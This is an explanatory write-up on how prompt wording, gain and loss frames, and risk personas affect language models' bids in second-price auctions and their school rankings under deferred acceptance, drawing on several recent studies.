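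The full version of the first text also includes an instruction to think of the bid as a maximum price and a statement that the winner pays what others bid. All four models had smaller errors with this version, though any of its three sentences could be responsible. Their bids went from an average of $2.67 below value to $1.53 below, so they still underbid on average. Claude 3.5 Haiku went from $0.49 below value to $0.30 above. This suggests a weakness in the statement that a bidder's own bid doesn't set the price, which is true but incomplete. A bidder who learns only this might bid very high and win at a price above the item's value.

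The second text describes two paths. On the first, your bid is higher than the others, and you win and pay the second-highest bid. On the second, your bid is lower, and you lose and pay nothing. The text ends with the point that your bid determines which path you are on, but not the payment. With this description, GPT-4o's average bid rose from $3.28 below value to $0.86 below, Gemma's from $5.27 to $2.34 below, and Gemini's from $1.63 to $0.53 below. The average over all four models was $1.13 below value, compared with about $0.50 below when the researchers ran the auction as a real ascending clock. The description alone therefore closed about 70 percent of the gap between the two formats.

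The worst-case instruction had no detectable effect on the average error, perhaps because thinking about worst cases gives a reason not to overbid but no reason not to underbid, and these models mostly underbid. If an item is worth 30 to the bidder, the worst outcome of any bid up to 30 is a payoff of zero, and only a higher bid can lose money. Claude's results fit this explanation, since it planned to bid above value in a quarter of its baseline auctions and the instruction reduced its error. Gemma's don't, because it hardly ever planned to overbid and its error fell too.

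The models did follow the instruction. The share of their written plans that discussed a worst case rose from 2 to 43 percent, but none of the 600 plans written after the first text repeated its point, even though bids improved. Choosing between the two texts based on the models' explanations would therefore have led to the wrong choice.

One instruction asked models to find the best response to each bid that rivals might make, and whether some strategy works well regardless of what others do. It had almost no effect on the error (3.24 to 3.28). The two-path description, which does most of this reasoning for the bidder, helped these models much more, reducing the error by 60 percent.

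Asking models to predict their rivals' actions made all four of them bid worse. The prompt began "What do you expect the other players to do?" and ended "Does this affect what you should do?" In a second-price auction with private values, it doesn't. But people rarely ask such a question unless they think the answer could be yes, and a model trained on human writing may treat the question as a hint that it is. One of GPT-4o's plans shows the kind of reasoning the prompt encourages. GPT-4o valued the item at $33, assumed the others would bid $25 to $30, and bid $31. If one of the others had bid $32, GPT-4o would have missed a profit of $1.

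A further prompt included a question about what rivals expect the bidder to do. It raised the average error by almost as much, but Gemini's error fell and the overall change was not statistically significant. Mentioning rivals doesn't always raise the error, since the text that described all bidders as rational reduced it by about a third. That text ended with the question of whether all rational bidders would converge on one strategy, which suggests that the problem has one right answer and that guessing is unnecessary.

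### Text added to deferred acceptance

Zhu and colleagues ran similar tests with students ranking four schools under deferred acceptance. These are the average ranking errors for the same four models.

| Text added to the prompt | Ranking error |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2% |
| "Rejections only redirect, never eliminate" | 0.2% |
| The outcomes set out as a tree | 1.7% |
| Look two steps ahead | 5.1% |
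| Predict what other students will do | 5.1% |
| Look one step ahead | 7.8% |
| Think about what other students expect you to do | 9.1% |

The sentence about rejections nearly eliminated the errors. The remaining error of 0.2 percent is what would result if about one student in 80 swapped two neighbouring schools in their ranking. The sentence addresses the usual reason for misreporting, the fear that a student who applies to a popular school and is turned down will lose a place elsewhere. That fear is groundless under deferred acceptance, as Ana's case showed, but it is justified under the Boston mechanism, where the same sentence would be bad advice.

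The tree of outcomes helped all four models, though less. It traces what happens after each acceptance or rejection. For example, if your first choice rejects you, you propose to your second, and so on. Claude's error fell from 5.8 to 2.0 percent and Gemini's from 7.6 to 2.8 percent. GPT-4o and Gemma made fewer errors to begin with and improved by smaller amounts.

The one-step prompt asked which school the student would apply to after a rejection, then asked, "Does this affect how you should rank schools?" The correct answer is again no. Gemma's error rose from 2.6 to 12.7 percent and GPT-4o's from 1.0 to 4.8 percent, while Claude and Gemini hardly changed. Zhu and colleagues suggest that thinking through rejections can lead a model to second-guess its ranking strategically without showing it that doing so is pointless.

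Another possible explanation is that this prompt also changed the description of the rules. The standard version explains that each school accepts applicants tentatively. The one-step version replaced this with a shorter account in which the student proposes to a school and, "If accepted, you're matched there". It left out that the school can later drop the student for someone it prefers. A reader could easily take this for the Boston mechanism, where playing safe is sometimes the better strategy. Some of the extra errors may be sensible responses to seemingly different rules, in which case the change was not payoff-preserving. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since the tree of outcomes uses similar wording and reduced the error. A fairer test would give some students the shortened rules without the look-ahead question. Zhu and colleagues list such a prompt but report no result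 for it.

The prompts about other students' behaviour and expectations slightly improved Gemini's school rankings but worsened those of the other three models. Gemma's worsened most, with an error of 14.3 percent under the prompt about what others expected of it. That error is equivalent to nearly nine in ten students each swapping one neighbouring pair of schools. Every prompt listed the popular schools, which gave a student thinking about the competition an obvious reason to rank one of them lower.

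The paper gives no significance tests for the matching results. The rise from 4.2 to 5.1 percent could easily be chance, but the fall to 0.2 percent and Gemma's large increases are much harder to explain by chance.

### The first-price habit

The models' most common plan in second-price auctions was to bid slightly below value, which is a strategy for first-price auctions. In one typical case, the item was worth $34 to GPT-4o and it bid $33.90. Its stated reason was that staying below $34 would ensure positive earnings. But the winner of a second-price auction pays the second-highest bid, so bidding ten cents less could not lower the price GPT-4o would pay.

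The best evidence that this is a habit comes from changing the payment rule. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o bid in first-price, second-price and third-price auctions. In a third-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the third-highest bid. With three bidders and the usual assumptions, everyone bids twice their value in equilibrium, because the price will be well below the winning bid.

| Payment rule | Plans that intended to bid below value | Average bid as a share of value | Benchmark bid as a share of value |
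|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 66% | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Second-price | 68% | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Third-price | 60% | 0.88 | 2.00 |

The benchmark triples from the first row to the last, but GPT-4o's bids rise by only 6 percent of value, so the model barely responds to the payment rule. In Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, GPT-4 models that were given no chance to plan or reflect also bid about the same in first-price and second-price auctions.

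The habit explains some models' bids better than others'. Gemini 2.0 Flash bid between 0.88 and 0.93 of its value under all three rules, much like GPT-4o. Gemma's bids fell when they should have risen, from 0.85 of value in first-price auctions to 0.75 in third-price ones. Its plans focused less on keeping a profit margin than on avoiding overpaying in general. Three-quarters of its second-price plans contained no rule that tied the bid to the item's value, and in those cases it bid $6.05 too little on average. Claude 3.5 Haiku bid close to value or slightly above it under every rule. It was the only model that called the second-price auction a first-price one, in 19 percent of its baseline plans, yet it was the most likely to plan an overbid.

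If many models do start from a first-price habit, the results for the added texts make more sense. The two texts that helped most explain that the bid and the payment are separate, which is what the habit gets wrong. Predicting rivals is useful in a first-price auction, so prompting models to predict them encourages the wrong kind of reasoning. This explanation is still an inference, because the models' plans can't show how the helpful texts worked. The models rarely described the payment rule correctly in their plans, and they did so no more often after reading those texts.

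### A correct restatement that misled a strong model

Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model, did not do this under the standard rules and always bid exactly its value. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the paragraph about payment with another correct description of the same rule, the model's average error rose from zero to $8.70.

The standard paragraph says that the highest bidder wins and "pays the second-highest bid", then explains how winning changes the bidder's earnings. The replacement introduces a "price to win", which is "set to the highest bid placed by any other player". A player who bids more than this will "win the item and pay this price". The replacement adds only that earnings stay the same for a player who doesn't win.

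The two descriptions give the same result for any set of bids. Suppose the item is worth 30 to you and your rivals bid 12 and 21. Your price to win is 21. If you bid more than 21, you win and pay 21, the second-highest of the three bids. If you bid less, you lose and pay nothing. Your own bid doesn't affect the price to win, so bidding 30 is still a dominant strategy.

Sonnet 5 responded as if the new paragraph described a first-price auction. It wrote about "the symmetric Nash equilibrium bidding strategy in a first-price auction" and bid the first-price benchmark, which is two-thirds of value with three bidders. In the example above, Sonnet 5 would bid 20, lose to the rival who bid 21, and miss a profit of 9.

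The size of the error suggests that the model bid two-thirds of its value almost every time. Always doing so would give an average error of a third of the average value of $24.50, or about $8.17, and the actual figure was close to that. Across all its auctions, Sonnet 5 derived the first-price formula in 145 plans, most of them after reading this description, and those bids averaged $8.81 below value.

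Several features of the new paragraph could have caused the misreading:

- The words "second-highest" are gone. They are the clearest sign of which auction this is. The new text has "highest bid" instead, and the only thing that separates it from a first-price rule is the phrase "placed by any other player".
- "Price to win" sounds like the amount you have to offer in order to win. In government contracting the phrase means roughly that, and a contractor who wins gets the price it quoted. Someone who understands it this way will take "pay this price" to mean that winners pay their own bid.
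- The paragraph doesn't state what happens to a winner's earnings. The standard text subtracts the second-highest bid from them, which gives a careless reader a second chance to notice the rule.

Zhu and colleagues changed all of these at once, so nobody can tell from their experiment which one mattered. Researchers could find out by putting them back one at a time, for example by adding "the second-highest bid overall" in brackets after "price to win".

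The same paragraph had no effect on GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini, which continued to bid their exact value. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from $0.12 to $2.24. The average error of the four older models rose from $3.20 to $3.55, which could easily be chance. The error rose most for a model that had been bidding perfectly.

A model that bids two-thirds of its value in every auction has to know the first-price formula and apply it consistently. The older models seldom derived anything. In about 14,000 second-price plans, they worked out the equilibrium of the wrong auction only 12 times. Their bids were already wrong in many different ways, so a confusing description could not make them much worse. Sonnet 5 correctly solved whichever auction it took the description to mean, so a single misreading made nearly all its bids wrong in the same way.

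How underbidding affects a bidder's profit depends on how the others bid. Against two rivals who bid their true values, someone who bids two-thirds of their value gives up about 26 percent of their expected profit, because they lose auctions they could have won at a profit. If all three bidders make the same mistake, the bidder with the highest value still wins but pays a third less, which benefits the bidders at the seller's expense.

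The result shows that a correct description can still fail, but it comes from one run with one phrasing, so it can't show how often this happens. A designer could check whether a model understands the rule by giving it a few sets of bids and asking who wins and what they pay. If the bids are 30, 21 and 12 and the model answers "the winner pays 30", it has misunderstood the rule, whatever it later bids.

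### What descriptions do for people

The "price to win" text comes from research on human participants. The economists Yannai Gonczarowski, Ori Heffetz and Clayton Thomas proposed in 2023 that mechanisms be described as menus. Everyone else's reports determine a menu of outcomes available to you, and you get the one your own report ranks highest. In a second-price auction, the menu is to get the item and pay the highest rival bid, or to get nothing and pay nothing. Your bid can't change the menu, so you have no reason to misstate your preferences.

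The same idea applies to deferred acceptance. In the earlier example, Ana can't get into X, because Ben ranks it first and X prefers him. Her menu is therefore Y and Z, and the procedure gives her whichever she ranks higher. Ranking Y first instead of X wouldn't change her menu or move her up Y's ranking.

A menu description seems easier to understand than an account of who applies where in each round, but it has changed people's choices little in experiments. Shah and colleagues report that it had no reliable effect on human bids in second-price auctions. In the figures they use, bids were off by $0.51 on average under the traditional description and $0.55 under the menu, and 37 and 34 percent of bids, respectively, were truthful. Gonczarowski, Heffetz, Thomas and Guy Ishai tested a menu description of deferred acceptance in a later laboratory experiment. According to Zhu and colleagues'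 summary, participants understood significantly better that truthful ranking was safe, but their rankings improved only modestly on average.

Sonnet 5's behavior was not predictable from the human results. People who find the menu confusing will probably fall back on rough rules of thumb, which will vary from person to person. Very few will recall the equilibrium formula for a first-price auction and apply it to the cent. A description that has tested well with people therefore still needs to be tested with each model that will read it.

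Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch found in 2022 that more people bid truthfully in a sealed-bid auction when the instructions describe it as a rising clock, with each bid serving as the price at which the bidder automatically drops out. Shah and colleagues gave models a description of this type. The scaled absolute deviation fell from 11.8 to 6.2 percent for GPT-4o, from 26.3 to 13.5 for Gemma, and from 8.1 to 7.1 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but rose from 5.0 to 9.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude's improvement was mixed, since small underbids replaced its overbids and the share of its bids within 2 percent of value dropped from 28 to 7 percent. The researchers point out that Gemini was already closest to truthful bidding and so had the least to gain. That would explain a lack of improvement, but not an error that nearly doubled. Zhu and colleagues tested two clock descriptions,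 and both also made Gemma's bidding much better and Gemini's much worse.

### The claim that models are "not very sensitive"

In the July 2025 version of their paper, Shah and colleagues wrote that models are "not very sensitive to naive changes in prompts (e.g., language, currency)". They ran the auctions in euros, roubles, yen and rupees, translated the rules into Spanish, Chinese, Russian and Hindi, and tried prompts in the style of other auction experiments. None of these changes was meant to explain the payment rule better or to suggest a way of reasoning about it, so their statement need not contradict the results above.

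The evidence for low sensitivity is also fairly weak. The researchers compared the currencies and languages by looking at plots of bids against values, and did not calculate an error for each version or test whether the versions differed. One of the four translations gave a clearly different result. In the Russian first-price auction, the model bid close to its full value, which leaves almost no profit. The translation may have caused this, but a company with Russian prompts would have the same problem either way.

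The bids in this study were also so scattered that a shift of a dollar or two from a change of wording would be hard to see in a plot. In the English second-price auctions, 66 percent of bids were below value, 22 percent were equal to it and 12 percent were above. Part of the scatter was deliberate, since each bidder played 15 rounds and the prompt told it to explore many strategies, including risky ones, to gather information. When the researchers switched to a single round and asked only for the highest expected profit, overbidding almost disappeared.

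The paper reports that other changes to the text had large effects on second-price bids. It uses a statistic called R² to measure how well the rule "bid your value" fits the bids. A score of 1 means every bid equals the bidder's value, and a negative score means the rule fits worse than guessing the average bid every time. The score was 0.48 with the standard prompt. Telling models that economists had found bidding one's value to be the dominant strategy raised it to 0.95. Telling them that economists recommended bidding half of one's value lowered it to −0.83. Some bidders seemed to notice that the false advice was bad and raised their bids in later rounds, but never all the way to their value.

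The score also rose, to 0.84, with an instruction that didn't tell the model what to bid. It asked the model to pick a possible bid, guess how others would bid, and then consider what would happen if it bid lower or higher. This is surprising, because guessing what rivals will do made bids worse in the later experiments. The instruction may have helped because it has the model hold rivals' bids fixed and vary only its own, which is how one discovers that a lower bid never reduces the price. But the prompt asking models to consider each bid that rivals might make calls for similar reasoning, and it had no effect on the 2026 panel. The wording may not explain the different results, because the two studies used different models, and bidders in the earlier one also saw the results of each round and reflected on them.

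The 2025 study included the "price to win" paragraph word for word, and it slightly improved the fit for GPT-4, from 0.48 to 0.53. The same paragraph made no detectable difference to the four older models in the 2026 experiments and ruined the bids of Claude Sonnet 5, so whether a wording is harmless depends on the model.

The current version of the paper, from September 2026, no longer describes models as insensitive to naive changes. Shah and colleagues dropped the tests of currencies and languages. They also dropped the menu description, saying it had no effect on people and so gave no human result for the models to match. The only rewording they kept is the clock description, which significantly changed the bids of every model they tested it on.

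## Gain, loss and ownership frames

A frame describes the same outcomes as gains from a low starting point, as losses from a high one, or as changes to something the bidder already owns. It doesn't explain the rules or tell the model how to reason. People often react to frames because they are *loss averse*, meaning that a loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size. Researchers measure loss aversion with a weight on losses. Someone with a weight of 2 refuses a coin toss that could win $15 or lose $10, because losing $10 matters as much to them as winning $20.

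### What loss aversion predicts for a bid

Suppose a bidder cares only about their final wealth. They start with $49, the item is worth $30 to them, and the price turns out to be $22. If they win, they have the equivalent of $57, and if they lose, they have $49. Compared with $40, winning is a gain of $17 and losing is a gain of $9. Compared with $70, winning is a loss of $13 and losing is a loss of $21, so winning is better by $8 in both cases.

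Let w be the bidder's starting money, v the value, p the price and r the reference point, which is the total they compare outcomes with. Winning gives a utility of u(w + v − p − r) and losing gives u(w − r). For any increasing function u, winning is better exactly when v is greater than p, so bidding v remains a dominant strategy however loss averse the bidder is.

The result changes if the bidder keeps the item and the money in separate mental accounts. If the item counts as a gain of v and the payment p as a loss with weight L, winning is worth v − Lp and losing is worth zero. The bidder wants to win only when p is below v/L, so they should bid v/L. If v is 30 and L is 2, they should bid 15. If the highest rival bid is 20, they lose the auction and miss a profit of 10, because paying 20 would feel like losing 40.

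A bidder could also think of the item as already theirs, so that losing the auction means losing the item. If they treat the payment as an ordinary cost, they would bid up to Lv, which is 60. If they count both the missed item and the payment as losses, the weights cancel out.

| What counts as a loss | Bid for an item worth 30, with a loss weight of 2 |
|---|---|
| Only an overall loss | 30 |
| The payment | 15 |
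| Missing the item | 60 |
| Both the payment and missing the item | 30 |

Loss aversion alone therefore doesn't predict whether a loss frame will raise or lower bids. The direction also depends on which accounts the frame encourages the bidder to use. For an owner who cares only about profit, the right bid is 30 in every row.

In a first-price auction, the reference point can change a loss-averse bidder's best bid even with one account. With separate accounts, and rivals who share the same loss weight L, the usual benchmark bid is also divided by L. If L is 2, a bidder with a value of 30 and two rivals would bid 10 instead of 20.

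### Five frames in second-price auctions

Zhu and colleagues tested five frames on their four older models:

- The gain frame presents every outcome as a gain from zero and tells the bidder "you cannot lose money".
- The loss frame gives the bidder a starting sum equal to the highest possible value and presents outcomes as losses from it. It adds, "Think carefully about what you might lose".
- The mixed frame splits each outcome into a part labelled as a gain and a part labelled as a loss, and asks the bidder to weigh both.
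- The endowment frame also gives the bidder some money at the start, and describes the payment as a deduction "from your endowment".
- The buying-and-selling frame compares the price at which the bidder would sell the item with the price at which they would buy it.

The gain frame isn't quite true, because someone who bids more than the item is worth to them can win and lose money. The starting sums in the loss and endowment frames don't affect the best bid, since the bidder has the money whether or not they win.

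| Frame | Average signed deviation | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$2.67 | $3.13 |
| Gain | −$2.51 | $3.06 |
| Loss | −$3.44 | $3.73 |
| Mixed | not stated | $3.68 |
| Endowment | −$3.40 | $4.00 |
| Buying and selling | −$2.17 | $2.46 |

None of these changes in absolute error was statistically significant after correction for testing twenty treatments. The endowment frame raised the error most (q = 0.10). The signed averages suggest that the loss and endowment frames made underbidding worse, but with one wording and one run per model, this could easily be chance.

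Zhu and colleagues remark that this direction is the opposite of what a naive application of loss aversion would predict. They don't spell out that prediction, but they may mean that a loss-averse bidder hates to lose the item and therefore bids more, as in the third row of the table of predictions. But the endowment frame describes the payment, not the missed item, as something taken from the bidder. If that leads a model to use separate accounts, loss aversion should make it bid less, which matches the observed direction. The loss frame is harder to interpret, because "what you might lose" could mean the money or the item.

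The small size of the effect is a bigger problem for this explanation. Values average about $24.50, so the average bid was about $21.83 without a frame and $21.06 with the loss frame. Dividing the first bid by the second gives a loss weight of about 1.04, and the endowment frame gives nearly the same figure. A weight of 2 would have cut the average bid roughly in half.

A warning about losses may simply have made the models more cautious, widening the profit margin they already keep without any separate accounts. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by checking whether the shift grows with value. A loss weight of 1.04 lowers a bid of $10 by about $0.40 and a bid of $40 by about $1.50, whereas a slightly larger fixed margin lowers both by the same amount.

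The mixed frame should be the best test of separate accounts, because it sets out those accounts for the bidder. It raised the absolute error by $0.55, which was not statistically significant after correction. However, 45 percent of the models' written plans under this frame used words about risk, compared with 32 percent without a frame. Part of this increase comes from the models repeating the prompt's vocabulary.

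The buying-and-selling frame had the smallest error of the six conditions, but its effect varied from model to model. People who own an item typically ask more for it than buyers would pay, which economists call the *endowment effect*. Thinking about a high selling price might similarly raise a model's bid, and almost any text that raises bids will look like an improvement for models that underbid. The frame isn't a reliable way to improve bids, because the same text could make a model that already bids its value overbid.

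### The same frames in school matching

The frames did more harm when the models ranked schools under deferred acceptance. Most frames raised the ranking error above the 4.2 percent baseline, and the endowment and buying-and-selling frames raised it most. Across the models with data, the error under the buying-and-selling frame was about 12.6 percent, equivalent to three in four students swapping a neighbouring pair of schools in their rankings. Claude 3.5 Haiku was especially sensitive to these frames.

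Simple loss aversion can't explain this. Each student gets one school and pays nothing, so there is no payment to weigh separately from the school. A student who dreads ending up at a bad school still prefers better schools to worse ones, so truthful ranking is still a dominant strategy. That could change only if the student's reference point depended on the ranking itself. For example, a student might leave a popular school off the top of the list to avoid getting their hopes up.

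More likely, the frames confused the models. A comparison of buying and selling prices has no obvious use in ranking schools, and a model that tries to use it anyway may treat the decision as a trade-off. The prompts to consider other students' rankings may have done harm in a similar way.

### How loss averse newer models are

Zhu and colleagues report no results for these five frames on the stronger models they tested later. The best available evidence on newer models comes from gambles. It can show how much a model's bid would fall if the model separated the item from the payment in an auction, but not whether the model would separate them.

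Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, gave nine models choices between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds. To measure loss aversion, they had the models choose between nothing for certain and a gamble that could win one amount or lose another. The amounts ranged from £0.20 to £12. They fitted a curve to each model's choices to estimate its loss weight, allowing each extra pound to matter less as the amounts grow. The last column of the table, calculated from these curves, shows how much a model would have to stand to win before it risked losing £10 on a coin toss.

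| Model | Loss weight | Win needed to risk £10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.59 | £14.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | £10.50 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.08 | £10.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.08 | £10.40 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.05 | £11.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.04 | £11.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.03 | £11.00 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.03 | £10.10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | £4.50 |
| People (standard estimate) | 2.25 | £25.10 |

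The results for the top and bottom models in the table are the least informative. Llama 4 Maverick's choices barely depended on which option was worth more on average, and no curve fitted them well. GPT-4o mini took more than half of the gambles that were worth less than the sure amount. To accept a gamble, the other seven would need the possible gain to exceed the possible loss by 1 to 12 percent, depending on the model. If one of these seven treated the payment in a second-price auction as a separate loss, it would bid roughly $27 to $30 for an item worth $30.

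A model's description of its feelings is a poor guide to these choices. When Marks and Vollberg asked models to rate how a single win or loss would feel, most rated gains as more intense than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash gave large wins the top happiness score but put large losses only about halfway down the unhappiness scale. When two of the models rated all the outcomes together, their ratings became nearly proportional to the money. A bidder that weighs winning against losing also compares outcomes, so ratings of single outcomes are probably little help in predicting bids.

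Other studies have found similar results, at least for models that reason at length before answering. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found little loss aversion in the small model Qwen3-4B with its "thinking" mode on. It also found a reversed endowment effect, with selling prices below buying prices. If this reversal is common, framing an item as already owned may lower a model's valuation instead of raising it. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) reports loss weights above 1 for some models and below 1 for others.

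Reasoning also matters in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which compares 20 models with 360 people. Models trained for mathematical reasoning hardly reacted to whether a choice involved gains or losses, while conversational models reacted more than people did. Comparisons between open models with and without reasoning training suggest that this training causes the difference.

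However, this study doesn't test framing in the sense used here. It counts a model as consistent if the model is as likely to choose an option in the gain version as to reject it in the loss version. That measure makes sense if the loss version turns each gain into an equal loss, so that the better option becomes the worse one, but then the payoffs have changed and not just the description. Someone who dislikes risk may sensibly take the safe option in both versions, and would get a low consistency score.

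Loss weights are also hard to estimate accurately. When both options involve only losses, a higher weight makes the gap between them look bigger, but so does assuming that the model chooses more decisively, and the data can't separate the two. In the study by Ge and colleagues, one standard method gave several models a loss weight of 1,000, the highest value it allowed. Very consistent choices also make the weight hard to determine. In a stock-trading version of their experiment, Marks and Vollberg found that some models almost always chose the option with the higher average payoff and refused every gamble whose possible gain and loss were equal. Any weight slightly above 1 fits that pattern, so the refusals may only show how the models break ties, not that they are loss averse.

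### Preference or recall

Language models' training data includes descriptions of the classic framing experiments and their results. A model that reacts to a loss frame may therefore be reproducing the human behavior described there, and the reaction might disappear in a task that looks less like an experiment.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested this with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. Bose gave the model both versions of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, as well as an equivalent problem about invented logistics failures. Half the prompts named the experiment, and the other half presented the choice as a routine task. The table shows the framing effect, which is the share of sure choices under the gain frame minus the share under the loss frame. The effect was 0.50 in the original experiment with people.

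| Scenario | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Disease problem | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Invented problem | 0.02 | 0.79 |

With the name, the model took the sure option in the disease problem 99 percent of the time under the gain frame and 38 percent under the loss frame. Without the name, the framing effect nearly vanished because the model almost always took the sure option under both frames. Its tendency to choose it may have been strong enough to hide a small effect.

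The effect was larger for the invented problem than for the disease problem, whereas the reverse would be expected if the model had only memorised the textbook result. Bose suggests that the model may have learned a general script in which people in framing experiments respond differently to gains and losses. The study used only one scenario of each kind, though, so the difference between 0.62 and 0.79 may come from the particular stories.

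Naming the experiment could also work as an instruction, since telling a model that it is in a framing study hints at the answers the researcher wants. Bose's conformity test fits this reading. When the experiment was unnamed, gpt-oss-120B never followed a group's wrong answer about the length of a line, but it did so 83 percent of the time when the prompt named the experiment. In some replies it gave the correct answer and then wrote that it would go along with the group. But the model showed practically no *sunk cost effect*, the tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent, whether or not the prompt named it. A useful next step would be to give an experiment the wrong name, such as calling a framing problem a conformity study, and see which bias appears.

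The auction frames fall between Bose's two conditions. They don't announce an experiment, but a model might recognise starting sums and comparisons of buying and selling prices, which are common in behavioral economics. Running the same auctions with and without the experiment's name would show how much this recognition matters. A frame that changes bids only when the prompt names the experiment is a much smaller concern for a company whose prompts would never name it.

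Information about other people's loss aversion can also change a model's choices. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) offered GPT-4o coin tosses that could win $6 or lose various amounts. With no extra text, its average loss weight was 1.09, about the weight of a model that accepted a possible loss of $5 but refused $6. After it read a review abstract reporting strong loss aversion in people, its weight rose to 1.79, closer to that of a model that accepted $3 but refused $4. With an abstract reporting almost no loss aversion, the weight was 1.04. Qwen 2.5 showed a much smaller difference in the same direction, with a weight of 1.17 after the first abstract and 1.05 after the second.

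The researchers call this mimicry, but the prompt instructed the models to answer using only the information provided. Taken literally, this left little to base an answer on except the loss aversion described in the abstract, so the models may just have been following instructions.

Another of their experiments is more convincing. The models read about an invented study in which most people either turned down or accepted gambles with roughly equal gains and losses, and then made their own choices. Qwen's loss weight was 1.74 after reading that most people turned the gambles down and about 0.93 after reading that most accepted them. GPT-4o's loss weights were about 1.24 and 1.07. It made almost no difference whether the invented study had 43 participants or 10,583, although a result from 43 people is much weaker evidence about people in general. Neither result is a reason for a model to turn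 down a profitable gamble.

Yechiam and Tarabeih tested only gambles, so bids may not move in the same way. If GPT-4o applied a loss weight of 1.79 in a second-price auction and treated the payment as a separate loss, it would bid about $17 for an item worth $30, compared with about $27.50 at its usual weight of 1.09.

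## Personas and risk attitudes

A prompt can also describe the bidder, for example as a cautious person, a gambler or a retired nurse. In most tasks, nobody can say how much such a persona should change the answer. Risk attitudes in auctions are an exception, because theory gives the best bid for any degree of caution.

### What caution should do to a bid

Suppose a profit of x is worth xʳ to the bidder. If r is 1, the bidder is risk neutral. If r is 0.5, a profit of $16 is worth only twice as much as a profit of $4, so the bidder values a coin toss for $16 or nothing the same as a sure $4. A lower r means a stronger dislike of risk, and an r above 1 means the bidder likes risk.

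In a first-price auction with the usual evenly spread values, a bid of b beats all n − 1 rivals with a probability proportional to bⁿ⁻¹, as before. Winning is now worth (v − b)ʳ instead of v − b, so the bidder should maximise (v − b)ʳ × bⁿ⁻¹. This peaks where (n − 1)(v − b) = rb. If all the bidders have the same r, the benchmark bid is therefore

b = (n − 1)v ÷ (n − 1 + r)

With three bidders, the bid rises from 0.67 of the bidder's value at r = 1 to 0.80 at r = 0.5. Raising the bid works like insurance, because the bidder accepts a smaller profit from winning in return for a smaller chance of getting nothing.

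The table gives the best bids for an item worth $30 when the bidder faces two rivals. The first column describes each risk attitude by the sure amount the bidder values as much as a coin toss for $10 or nothing.

| Value of the coin toss | r | Best first-price bid | Best second-price bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 0.50 | $24.00 | $30 |
| $4.00 | 0.76 | $21.80 | $30 |
| $5.00 | 1.00 | $20.00 | $30 |
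| $6.00 | 1.36 | $17.90 | $30 |

The last column never changes, because bidding one's value is a dominant strategy. Caution should therefore not lower the bid in either auction.

### Coin-toss personas in auctions and matching

Zhu and colleagues gave their four older models personas based on this kind of coin toss. The risk-averse persona included the sentence "You would only pay $4 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10." The risk-neutral persona would pay $5 and the risk-seeking one $6. These are the results for second-price auctions.

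| Persona | Average signed deviation | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$2.67 | $3.20 |
| Risk averse | −$4.71 | $4.71 |
| Risk neutral | −$1.82 | $2.57 |
| Risk seeking | not stated | $3.49 |

The risk-averse persona lowered the average bid by about $2 and made all four models less accurate. The signed and absolute deviations from value are the same size, so almost no bids were above value. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which planned to overbid in a quarter of its ordinary auctions, must have nearly stopped overbidding.

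The increase in error is significant after correction for testing twenty treatments (q = 0.027), but not in a stricter test that counts each model as one observation. With only four models, that test can hardly ever produce a significant result. Comparison with the risk-neutral persona gives better evidence because that persona serves as a placebo. It uses the same coin toss and nearly the same words, but bids under it were $2.89 higher on average than under the risk-averse persona. The risk attitude itself therefore seems to affect bids, not just the extra text about gambling.

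With the risk-seeking persona, the average error rose by only $0.29 (q = 0.93), but this average combines large changes in opposite directions. Claude 3.5 Haiku went from bidding slightly below value to bidding $8.40 above it, which exposes its owner to winning at a loss. If the four models made equal numbers of bids, the other three had an average error of at most about $1.85, compared with roughly $3.60 without a persona. These three had been underbidding, so a push towards boldness moved them closer to the right bid, even if they understood the auction no better.

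The personas also changed the models' written plans. The share of plans that used words about risk rose from 29 to 99 percent under the risk-averse persona, and the share that used aggressive language rose from 6 to 66 percent under the risk-seeking one. Some of this increase comes from the models repeating words in the prompt.

In deferred acceptance, the risk-averse persona raised the ranking error from 4.2 to about 18.8 percent, a large enough increase that it is unlikely to be chance. An error of 18.8 percent is equivalent to every student swapping one neighbouring pair of schools and about one student in eight swapping a second. The risk-neutral and risk-seeking personas also raised the error, though by less, so part of the increase probably comes from mentioning coin tosses at all in a school application.

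### Acting cautious

The models' plans often suggest that they mistook the second-price auction for a first-price one, but that mistake, combined with a correct adjustment for risk, would not explain the lower bids. In a first-price auction, a risk-averse bidder, such as someone who values the coin toss at $4, should bid more than a risk-neutral one, so the models would have raised their bids.

The models more likely acted out what "cautious" means in everyday life. A careful shopper spends less, and a careful applicant puts a safe school near the top of the list. Both habits are often sensible, but they are pointless under the rules of these two mechanisms. This would also explain Claude's overbidding, since a gambler in a story bids high, although a risk lover in a first-price auction should bid low.

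Perhaps the explanation is even simpler, and the models took the coin toss as a pricing rule and knocked a fifth off the item's value. The risk-averse persona pays $4 for a coin toss worth $5 on average, which is 80 percent of its value. The average bid under that persona was about 81 percent of the average item value of $24.50. The match may be a coincidence, since the 81 percent is an average over four models that behaved quite differently without a persona. The same rule would also have made Claude overbid by $4.90 instead of $8.40. Researchers could check by changing the $4 to $3 and seeing whether bids fall to about 60 percent of value.

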